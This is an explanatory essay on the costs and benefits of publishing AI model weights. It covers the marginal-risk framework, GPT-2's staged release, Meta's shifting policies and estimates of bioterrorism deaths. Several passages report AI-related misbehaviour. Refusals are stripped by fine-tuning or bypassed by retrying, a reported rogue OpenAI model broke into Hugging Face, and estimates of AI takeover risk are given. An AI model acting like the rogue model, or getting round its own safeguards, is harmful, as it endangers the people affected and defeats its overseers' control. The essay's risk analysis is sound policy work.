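# Deciding whether to publish an AI model's weights: costs, benefits and openness as the default

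## What publishing weights means and how the decision is weighed

An AI model's weights are the numbers that the model learns in training and that determine its output for any input. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, has 405 billion of them. Anyone with the file of weights, a program to run it and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish the file so that anyone can download, run and modify the model, which is then called an open-weight model. Others keep the model closed, which means they store the file on their own servers and offer the model only through a website, an app or a programming interface (API) that lets other software send it requests.

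Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of researchers. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives away something few others could make and permanently gives up control over it. Developers, researchers and governments have argued since 2019 about when publishing weights is a good idea.

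People often call open-weight models "open source", but few of them meet the definition. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the usual standard for software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also supply the weights, the full code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most developers that publish weights don't release the training data or training code, and Meta also attaches restrictive licence conditions to its Llama models. Access to closed models varies too. Some APIs only answer requests, while others let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. For safety, the most important distinction is whether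 people can download the weights or only use the model through an API.

### What the developer gives up

Nobody can recall published weights. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, which puts off casual users, but people who already have the file can pass it on. Some releases don't depend on a hosting site at all. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), cites Mixtral 8x7B, which the company Mistral AI published through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. A developer can open a closed model at any time. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. A developer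 that waits too long loses the benefits of the months in between, but it can still publish, whereas publishing too early can't be undone.

The developer also stops seeing what people do with the model, since they can run it on their own machines. It loses every safeguard it ran around the model, including filters on requests and answers, bans on abusive users, and the ability to fix a vulnerability for everyone at once. The safeguards that remain are those trained into the model, chiefly its refusal of harmful requests, and anyone with the weights can train those out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), estimated that this takes dozens of training examples and a matter of minutes. Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to retrain the model at all. For AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models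 on Cyber?* (2026), testers gave hacking tasks to DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and got past its occasional refusals by trying again a few times.

The freedom to modify a model accounts for much of the benefit as well as much of the risk. Supporters of open release point to:

- research, some of which needs the weights themselves, such as work on how models function inside;
- local control, since a hospital or a bank can keep its data on its own premises and no provider can change or retire the model it relies on;
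- competition, because small firms can build on a strong model without training one;
- inspection by outsiders, who can check what a developer claims about its model;
- a wider spread of power over how AI develops, beyond a few companies and countries.

These benefits are limited because weights alone do not reveal what a developer trained the model on, and a model that is free to download can be expensive to run. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues calculated in *Beyond Release* (2025) that running Llama 3.1 405B locally takes at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost about $200,000, not including servers.

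Critics point first to misuse, in cyberattacks, fraud or work on biological weapons. The cost of hardware limits that too, but only partly. As Tse and colleagues observe, one well-resourced team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result, which ordinary users can then use without any skill of their own. Dangerous capabilities can thus spread beyond anyone's oversight, and it is still unsettled who should be responsible for the harm when a third party has altered the model.

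### The decision as a comparison

Listing benefits and risks does not decide anything. A developer has to compare what will happen if it publishes with what will happen if it does something else:

net value of release = *B* − (*H*₁ − *H*₀)

Here *B* is the benefit that publication adds over the alternative, *H*₁ is the expected harm if the developer publishes, and *H*₀ is the expected harm if it takes the alternative. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. The difference in the bracket is the marginal risk. To estimate *H*₁, a developer has to consider what an attacker could turn the model into, which is the purpose of a worst-case test. *H*₀ is harder to estimate because it depends on the baseline, meaning the models and tools that people already have, and on which alternative the developer is considering.

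Suppose a developer has a model that is good at finding flaws in software, and the developer scores the benefit and harm of publishing its weights in the same units.

| Situation | Choice | Benefit of the model | Expected harm in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparable open-weight model exists | Keep it secret | 0 | 100 |
| | Offer a hosted service | 9 | 104 |
| | Publish the weights | 14 | 112 |
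| A rival has published a comparable model | Keep it secret | 0 | 111 |
| | Offer a hosted service | 4 | 112 |
| | Publish the weights | 8 | 114 |

In the first situation, publishing is better than secrecy because it adds 14 points of benefit and 12 of harm. But it is worse than the hosted service, because it adds 5 points of benefit and 8 of harm relative to hosting. A supporter who compares publishing with secrecy and a critic who compares it with hosting could agree on every number and still reach opposite conclusions. Once a rival has published, publishing becomes better than hosting. It then adds 4 points of benefit and only 2 of harm, because attackers can already get most of what they want elsewhere.

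Meanwhile the expected harm has gone from 100 to 114. Each developer can show that its release added less harm than benefit, but nobody has asked whether 114 is tolerable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that small increases can compound across releases into a large one. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, go further and call it "bad risk management policy" to judge an open-weight release by comparison with previous ones. The problem is worse when a developer compares its model with ones that its competitors have not published yet. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

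Ignoring the baseline also has a downside. In the second situation, withholding the weights would prevent 3 points of harm but lose 8 points of benefit. This is why people disagree about whether to use relative thresholds, which compare a model with others, or absolute ones, which don't.

*H*₀ also depends on who can get a substitute, and how soon. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds a mathematical model on the observation that withholding a model delays only the people who have no other route to the same capability. If a group finds substitutes at a rate *λ* per year, the chance that it still lacks one after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). If the published model would give that group a capability worth *q*, publication adds *q*·e^(−*λt*) to what the group could expect to have by then. Suppose the model is equally useful to sophisticated attackers, with a rate of 0.2, and defenders,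 with a rate of 1.5. After one year, publication has added 0.82*q* for the attackers and 0.22*q* for the defenders. If the rates were swapped, the gains would be too. A state agency that can steal or build an equivalent gains little from a release, while volunteers who maintain widely used software may gain a lot. But opportunistic attackers have few substitutes, so they receive nearly the full benefit of any release.

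Commey then scored four policies by their benefits minus their harms over time, with a one-off deduction for irreversible losses. The policies were hosted or gated access, a head start for selected defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and publication with minimal restriction. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publication with safeguards came out best in 43.6%, the head start in 31.3%, hosted or gated access in 18.3% and minimal restriction in 6.8%. The inputs are illustrative, so these shares are not the odds that each policy is best. When Commey widened the input ranges, the share for hosted or gated access rose to 32.3%, almost level with publication with safeguards. The exercise does show that general arguments about openness or delay cannot settle the choice without estimates of the benefits, harms and irreversible losses.

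### Where marginal risk comes from

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gave the comparison its present form. It is a position paper by 25 researchers, some at organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. They borrowed from threat modelling in computer security and proposed six steps for assessing any one kind of misuse. One of their worked cases, sexual images of real people made without consent, illustrates each step.

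1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the perpetrators are mostly individuals and online groups.
2. Establish the existing risk without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this purpose, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already generated over 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Establish the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove such images, and a nonprofit coordinates takedowns across them.
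4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, after which non-experts can use it easily. Developers of closed models can block such requests, and by 2024 there were real victims of open ones.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition. The models run on a phone or a laptop, so stopping their spread is not feasible, but acting against the distribution of specially tailored versions is.
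6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. In this case, models already in circulation will go on causing harm even if later ones have robust safeguards.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed considerable marginal risk here. Using the same steps, they judged the risk from automated discovery of software vulnerabilities to be low. Attackers already had good tools, there was no evidence that any attacker had succeeded with an open model, and defenders could use the same models to find flaws first.

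That second verdict dates from February 2024 and rested on an explicit assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Models have improved a great deal since then. AISI reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only four to seven months on its hacking tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. One of those tests simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, got as far on that test, on average, as a closed model from the previous November. AISI measured capability, which differs from marginal risk because attackers may also have access to closed models. Still, anyone repeating the 2024 analysis would need a different baseline and could not simply carry over its assumption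 about defence.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied their steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, from targeted email scams to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They noted that this did not make the studies wrong. The studies could not show, on their own, that open models had increased the risk. They also did not show that open models had not increased it, though it is easy to mistake an unmeasured risk for a small one. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with such baselines.

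The framework's creators acknowledge that it covers only known kinds of risk and offers no way to trade marginal risk against marginal benefit or to count the cost of not publishing. It helps estimate the bracketed part of the formula but not *B*. An analyst can use it to compare open release with an API, and not just with the world as it stands, provided the analyst also checks how well the API's safeguards work, since users get past those too.

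### The NTIA report of July 2024

The US government adopted a similar method a few months later. An executive order President Biden signed in October 2023 had called for a report on models with widely available weights, and NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, gathered 332 public comments before publishing it. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies or smaller models, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation. Under the last condition, every release raises the baseline for the next, so NTIA added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

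In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled out a future need for them. It advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time", to monitor the risks, and to keep the option of restricting some classes of model later. It proposed watching closed models for early warning, because it expected open ones to match them within months or years. NTIA was assessing the models of 2024, and it found that none, open or closed, yet gave users more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could find on the internet.

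NTIA acknowledged a weakness in its plan. Researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so they might find the evidence that would justify withholding a model's weights only after somebody has released a model with the same capabilities.

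## GPT-2 and Llama: two early precedents

OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, faced the problem of late evidence with its language model GPT-2 in 2019, five years before NTIA described the problem. It published the model in steps and studied the effects along the way. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, became the best-known defender of publishing weights with its Llama models, but later began to keep its strongest models closed.

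### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. Given a few lines, it could write a page or more of coherent prose. But even on familiar subjects, only about half of its attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset, and publishing a much smaller version with a technical paper.

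OpenAI feared that people would use the full GPT-2 model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. It cited no case in which anyone had done so with a language model. It called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and admitted that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could rebuild GPT-2 and publish the result, but it hoped that withholding the model would limit how many groups could do so at first and give the field time to discuss when to publish such models.

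In May OpenAI named its approach "staged release". The public got four versions over nine months:

| 2019 | Largest version anyone could download | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Published code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Shared the two larger versions with selected partners and published samples of the models' output |
| August | 774 million | Published a standard legal agreement for sharing models privately |
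| November | 1.5 billion | Published a tool for detecting GPT-2's text |

When deciding on the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how much human help that took, whether anyone was already misusing the model, how much demand there was for good uses, and how soon others would publish something similar. It judged that many groups could already train a model like the 355-million-parameter version. This was an argument from marginal risk, made five years before Kapoor and colleagues set out their framework.

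By August, OpenAI had four outside research institutions studying the full model in private. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had helped select GPT-2's samples. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious. But withholding the model was becoming less effective. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Later that month, two Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full model.

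OpenAI released the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 in November 2019. In a Cornell survey, readers had given its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million one, so the largest model seemed only slightly more convincing than the next largest. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. They tested four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, though the company had said in August that a usable system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. OpenAI released the model despite these findings, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

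This was weak evidence of safety because OpenAI couldn't see what people did with the files they had downloaded, acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat, and had not yet released the full model. The credibility scores were more informative because they showed how much each model size added to the one before. They came from partners with private access, so OpenAI could have collected them without publishing anything.

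### Was the caution needless?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up, but took no position on whether the company should have withheld the model. Others accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, a charge that a former intern at the company examined in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). Whatever OpenAI's motives for calling it dangerous, GPT-2 was a real advance. The former intern, who remembered searching a model's output for one plausible sentence while working on dialogue systems in 2016, was shocked by how well GPT-2 wrote.

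Some critics compared GPT-2 with Photoshop, which also lets people make fakes. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fakes had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Oren Etzioni headed the Allen Institute for AI, which had itself released a similar model, Grover, in stages. He told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, answered that the field would one day need historical examples of handling high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them.

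The critics were probably right that GPT-2 was not very dangerous, but that doesn't make the delay a mistake, because it postponed the full model's benefits by only nine months and OpenAI could end it at any time. The complaint about publicity is harder to dismiss, since fewer people may believe a developer's next warning if it cannot document the harms it has already warned of. Clark's defence also depends on whether others could reuse the example. OpenAI said in August that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million version might change its plans, but it did not say which findings or how much misuse, so another developer that copied the sequence of sizes would still not know when to stop.

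### Llama: a leak, then open releases

In February 2023, Meta released its first Llama models only to researchers who applied for access, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. The models came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. About a week later, someone posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, as a BitTorrent download. Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks before the release.

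The Llama leak exposed a weakness in vetting people before they download a model. OpenAI had also given GPT-2's weights to selected partners, but only to a few. When a developer approves many applicants, any one of them can pass on the file, and vetting then no longer controls who has it. A hosted service avoids this problem because users never receive the weights.

Meta kept releasing model weights afterwards. In July 2023 it let the public download Llama 2 and use it commercially for free, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed its permission. OSI objected that Llama 2 was not open source because Meta restricted how people could use it (Entrepreneur, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason'*). Llama 3 followed in April 2024. Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, and Zuckerberg defended the policy in a letter titled *Open Source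 AI Is the Path Forward*.

### Zuckerberg's case for open models

Zuckerberg's main analogy was Linux, the free operating system. In the early years of high-performance computing, large companies each invested in their own closed version of Unix. Linux overtook them because it cost less and developers could modify it freely, and it eventually became more secure too. Zuckerberg expected AI to go the same way. He argued that developers want to train models on their own data, keep that data private, and avoid depending on a supplier that can change its prices or terms. In a passage quoted by LWN, a Linux news site, he also said that openness would let more people share in AI's benefits and prevent power from ending up with a few companies.

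Zuckerberg openly described how Meta would benefit from publishing Llama's weights. Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's platform again. If outside developers adopted Llama, they would produce tools and improvements that Meta could use. Meta had already saved billions of dollars by publishing its server designs and letting suppliers standardise on them. He thought competition in AI was so close that publishing any one model would not give away a large advantage. Meta earned its money from advertising, so free weights did not undercut its revenue as they would for a company that sold access to its models.

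The argument can be right despite these interests, but the policy depends on them. A company that publishes weights because it doesn't sell access has less reason to publish once it starts selling access.

On safety, Zuckerberg separated accidental from deliberate harm. He thought open models should cause fewer accidents because more people can examine them. For deliberate harm, he distinguished small groups of criminals from hostile states. Criminals have less computing power than governments and large institutions, so if everybody has models of a similar generation, the defenders can run more of them and keep the criminals in check. Hostile states can steal models, because the weights fit on a portable drive and most technology companies could not stop a determined intelligence agency. He argued that closing American models would therefore leave the technology with a few large companies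 and America's adversaries, while universities and small businesses went without. He also proposed that a model's potential for harm should count only if it goes beyond what people can quickly find with a search engine.

The point about theft is strong for attackers who could steal the model, and it fits Commey's observation about who can find substitutes. But it doesn't justify giving the same model to a lone criminal who could not have stolen it. For that case Zuckerberg relied on defenders' greater computing power, which helps most when defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. It helps less against a biological attack, where one success may be enough and responders need vaccines, hospitals and time.

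The analogy with Linux also fails when it comes to repairs. A security flaw in Linux puts its users at risk, so they want the repair and most will install it. But an attacker benefits from a model's ability to help with an attack, and will keep the old version. Outsiders may well find the problem sooner when the weights are public, but they cannot remove it from copies that other people hold.

Even then, Zuckerberg's commitment was conditional. According to Dataconomy, he said on a podcast that year that Meta would not release a model openly if its capabilities changed in kind and Meta felt it was "not responsible to open source it".

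### Thresholds and second thoughts

Meta made that limit more definite in February 2025 with its Frontier AI Framework, of which Meta later issued a version 1.1. The framework covered catastrophic harm from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons. Meta first described specific outcomes to prevent, such as a model breaking into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. It then listed the ways in which an attacker could bring each one about, called threat scenarios, and sorted models into three levels:

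- Critical: the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out such a scenario, and Meta could not reduce the risk. Meta would stop development.
- High: the model would give significant uplift towards a scenario without being enough to carry it out. Meta would not release it until safeguards had brought the risk down.
- Moderate: the model would give no significant uplift. Meta could release it with suitable safeguards.

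Under these rules Meta had to assess a model before publishing it, which was a real change from saying that it would withhold one if it felt uneasy. However, the word "uniquely" sets a high bar and makes the top level partly relative, because Meta's model would not qualify if another available model could do the same thing. Several of Meta's listed safeguards, such as filters on requests and blocks on users in certain countries, also work only for a hosted model.

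In July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter about what he called personal superintelligence, AI more capable than people that would serve each person's own goals. He wrote that such AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). He did not cite a test result or an incident that had changed his mind.

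Journalists offered a commercial explanation. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* reports that Meta had begun to feel it was falling behind its competitors, and that in June 2025 it invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and reorganised its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs. It also notes that closed models are easier to make money from. Both explanations could be true. Zuckerberg publicly cited safety, but no published evidence shows how much it mattered inside the company.

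### What Meta publishes in 2026

In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, and kept its weights closed. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented a revised and renamed framework, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and a safety report on the model. Meta resumed open releases in August, weeks after signing an open letter supporting open models.

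| Model | Launch in 2026 | Weights by mid-October |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | Published on 15 October as Muse Spark Open |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Published at launch |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Early September | Closed |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | Closed |

Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and runs on a home computer with a single graphics card. Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, reports that it carries the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence with few conditions. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and its licence limits commercial use. Meta had first launched it with closed weights, as Patience (2026) notes in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, and promised to publish them five days later. When version 1.3 came out, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*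 that the company would not say whether it would open that one too. By the time the public could download Spark 1.2, Meta had a stronger model to sell, Muse Wonder. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta acknowledged Spark Open was the less capable of the two.

In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says it gave the model extra safety training because the weights would be public, and found that the model met the release thresholds in the company's framework. The announcement mentions "strong safeguards" but no worst-case test, in which Meta would have removed those safeguards and tried to strengthen the model's dangerous abilities. Meta referred readers to a separate document for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report later, so people could download the model before they could read the complete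 assessment. They also need less equipment to run it than before. Meta says that Spark Open has twice as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but runs on two Apple desktop computers because it uses only 42 billion parameters at a time.

Zuckerberg explained the return to open releases in his 10 August essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*. The practical reason was that Meta Superintelligence Labs was now "up and running", but his larger argument was about the balance of power. He argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would improve. He applied the same reasoning to hacking and cited a recent attack on Hugging Face. Reuters reported in *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) that a rogue OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, which defended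 itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restricted cybersecurity work. Zuckerberg also argued that Chinese developers led in open models and that the United States should remove obstacles to catching up, including restrictions on training data.

The Hugging Face case is good evidence that restrictions on closed models can hinder defenders. The thought experiment about lawyers supports a weaker conclusion than the one Zuckerberg drew. It is a reason to give everyone access to a capable model, but a cheap hosted service could do that without publishing the model's weights, and Meta itself offers Muse Wonder that way. Publishing weights does more to limit the provider's power, because users can keep a model that the provider wants to change or withdraw. However, this benefit applies only to models Meta chooses to publish.

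One of the business reasons for publishing weights had also changed. In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that publishing a model gave away no great advantage because competitors were so close. In 2026 he wrote that even a two-month lead was "incredibly valuable", because people always want the most advanced model. Meta kept Spark 1.2 closed for about ten weeks. That timing is consistent with protecting such a lead, but Meta has not said that this is why it delays releasing weights.

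### Who had to prove what

In February 2019 OpenAI required a reason to publish the full GPT-2, and withheld it because of harms it could imagine, planning to reconsider as it learned more. By November its standard for publishing was much lower. It treated the lack of observed misuse as a reason to release the model, even though its partners had shown that misuse was possible. This was easier to defend because copies had spread, so continued withholding would have prevented very little.

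Zuckerberg's 2024 letter put the burden of proof on those who wanted to withhold a model's weights. Meta would publish unless a model could do much more harm than a search engine made possible. The 2025 framework moved part of that burden back to Meta, which had to show that a model fell below the framework's thresholds. The August 2026 essay added a second check by giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria and review whether each release met them.

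In the same essay, though, Zuckerberg again put the burden of proof on critics when he discussed biological and chemical weapons. He argued that such attacks had been rare even though the means had existed for decades, and that Meta should adjust its strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". That policy may work for a hosted model, because the provider can add a safeguard the next day, but once Meta has published a model's weights, a change of strategy can only affect later models.

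## Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of lives lost and risks reduced

Zuckerberg planned to handle the risk of biological weapons by waiting for harmful examples and then adjusting. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to estimate the harm in advance in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). He guessed that publishing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. He still thought publishing them was probably worth it, because it might lower the chance that more powerful AI later kills far more people.

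Greenblatt wrote the post after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. He expected other companies to have such models soon, if they did not already. He thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that OpenAI's o3 could give this much help if testers drew out its full ability.

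### Where the 100,000 deaths come from

Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a very deadly event. Greenblatt put COVID-19's death toll at about 30 million and guessed that open-weight models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". But an increase of 0.1 percentage points adds only 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 from pandemics of that size would require an increase of about 0.33 percentage points.

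The other way to close the gap is to assume deadlier pandemics. Suppose open weights add a 0.1% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people and a 0.02% chance of one that kills 350 million. The first adds 30,000 expected deaths a year and the second 70,000. Greenblatt said that rare, extreme events account for much of the risk, and that one well-publicised attack might inspire others, as mass shootings do in the United States. So his numbers can be made consistent, but only by relying on extreme events for which nobody has data.

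A reader of the copy posted on the Effective Altruism Forum compared Greenblatt's figure with deaths from past epidemics. Epidemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023, which would be 2.36 million people a year at today's population. Greenblatt's figure would add about 4% to that.

Greenblatt's baseline is a world in which nobody publishes such a model and closed models have good safeguards. His figure of 100,000 therefore estimates the deaths from having any open-weight models with this ability, not from adding one more. A developer that publishes the second or tenth such model adds fewer deaths than the first did, and also less benefit.

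Greenblatt valued each life at 1 to 10 million dollars, so 100,000 deaths a year would cost 100 billion to 1 trillion dollars annually. To match that, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by about 0.1% to 1% compared with keeping the same model closed. He doubted that it would, and he thought release would do net harm on ordinary costs and benefits alone.

### How small a reduction in takeover risk would make up for it

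Greenblatt's case for release depends on a different danger. He put the chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and take power for themselves, at roughly 30%. He expected takeover and other AI-related causes together to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. Next to numbers like these, 100,000 deaths is very little:

100,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0000125 = 0.00125%

If open weights lowered the chance of everyone dying by 0.00125 percentage points (1 in 80,000), for example from 30% to 29.99875%, the expected lives saved would equal the deaths they cause in a year. Offsetting five years of deaths would require a cut of 0.00625 percentage points. If a takeover killed two thirds of people on average, rather than everyone, the one-year figure would rise to about 0.0019 percentage points. Counting future generations would make the required cut smaller.

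But an equally small change in the wrong direction would double the expected death toll. Suppose open weights shift the chance of universal death by 0.1 percentage points, but nobody is sure in which direction. Over one year, publishing would save as many lives as it takes, in expectation, if the chance that it lowers the risk is about 50.6%. If that chance is 49%, publishing causes another 160,000 deaths in expectation, on top of the original 100,000. The verdict therefore depends mainly on whether open weights make takeover more or less likely, which nobody has measured, and hardly at all on whether bioterrorists would kill 50,000 people a year or 200,000. Greenblatt said that he would not fully justify his view on takeover risk because it depended on hard quantitative questions.

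He gave two reasons for expecting a reduction in risk. People outside the AI companies could do more safety research, because the weights would let them retrain a model however they like, study a version that doesn't refuse requests, and examine the model's internal workings. The public would also see what AI can do and might take the risks more seriously, including the risk that a small group of people uses AI to stage a coup. But outsiders could also use the weights to make AI more capable, which he considered probably bad on balance. He also speculated that free models might slow AI progress by reducing the largest companies' revenue.

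Greenblatt said his argument would be weaker if safety researchers had better access to closed models, which would give them much of what they need without also giving it to bioterrorists. It would also be weaker if companies and governments handled AI risks more competently, because there would be less takeover risk for open weights to reduce.

### Whether safety researchers use large open models

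One reader on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, objected that they had barely used DeepSeek's large open models, V3 and R1, and had instead used models with 8 or 32 billion parameters. If that is typical, developers could publish small models and keep large ones closed, and researchers would lose little. Small models would also take longer to become dangerous.

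Greenblatt replied that researchers did use a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and he expected them to move to larger ones as the tools improved. But he also thought there was a "substantial chance" that further open models would basically not matter. This concedes a lot, because outside research is one of only two benefits he was weighing against 100,000 deaths a year.

Developers' statements don't settle the matter. OpenAI told NTIA that open weights had helped academics study the internals of AI models, but the open models of its own that it named, CLIP and Whisper, work with images and speech and are not large language models. In November 2026 the American company Reflection published Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) argues that open weights let researchers inspect models, find vulnerabilities and make them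 safer.

The same report contains better evidence. Reflection ran twelve models from other developers through the same biology tests as Beam, used three large ones to grade answers, and read the models' written reasoning to see how they approached the tasks. So at least one company now uses large open models in its safety work. But most of this work was testing, which researchers can do through an API. Greenblatt's argument depends on research that requires access to the weights, and on large models being much better for that research than small ones.

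### How many people would try

Another LessWrong reader pointed out that terrorists could already kill many people cheaply without biological weapons. The security expert Bruce Schneier once ran a contest for such plots and received many, yet attacks designed to kill as many people as possible remain rare. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk a great deal, but said it was hard to be confident that nobody even slightly competent would try, and that a few attempts would be enough to justify the low probabilities he was using.

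*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) accounts for how rare such people are. Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, estimated how many people could make a virus in a laboratory, what share could also get the materials and avoid arrest, how many would want to carry out an attack, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people that epidemic would kill. He then supposed that AI let an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan the attack.

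That raises the number of people able to carry out an attack from 89,000 to 981,000, though almost none of them would attempt one. Righetti starts with a rate of 0.3 attempts a year per million biologists with a doctorate and laboratory experience. For other science graduates, he starts with a tenth of that rate but assumes that AI would double it. His estimates imply that, even with AI's help, there would be about one attempt worldwide every 20 years, and one in five attempts would cause an epidemic.

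Righetti warned that the historical record may be misleading. Public sources list about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, but some experts he spoke to believed that more than ten people there intend to use it each year. He also noted that al-Qaeda and ISIS had directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person, perhaps because a contagious weapon could kill their own supporters. A lone attacker may have fewer people to protect.

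*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports estimates of this risk that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. Experts had to say how the risk would change if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

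| Estimate | Event | Yearly chance, without and with AI help | Expected deaths a year, without and with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | A pandemic like COVID-19 | Up by somewhat more than 0.1 points | Up by 100,000 |
| Righetti | An epidemic started by one person or a very small group | 0.15% and 1.0% | 2,000 and 14,000 |
| Righetti's reviewers (median) | The same | 0.1% and 0.6% | 2,000 and 8,000 |
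| Williams and colleagues (median expert) | Any human-caused epidemic that kills over 100,000 | 0.3% and 1.5% | Not given |

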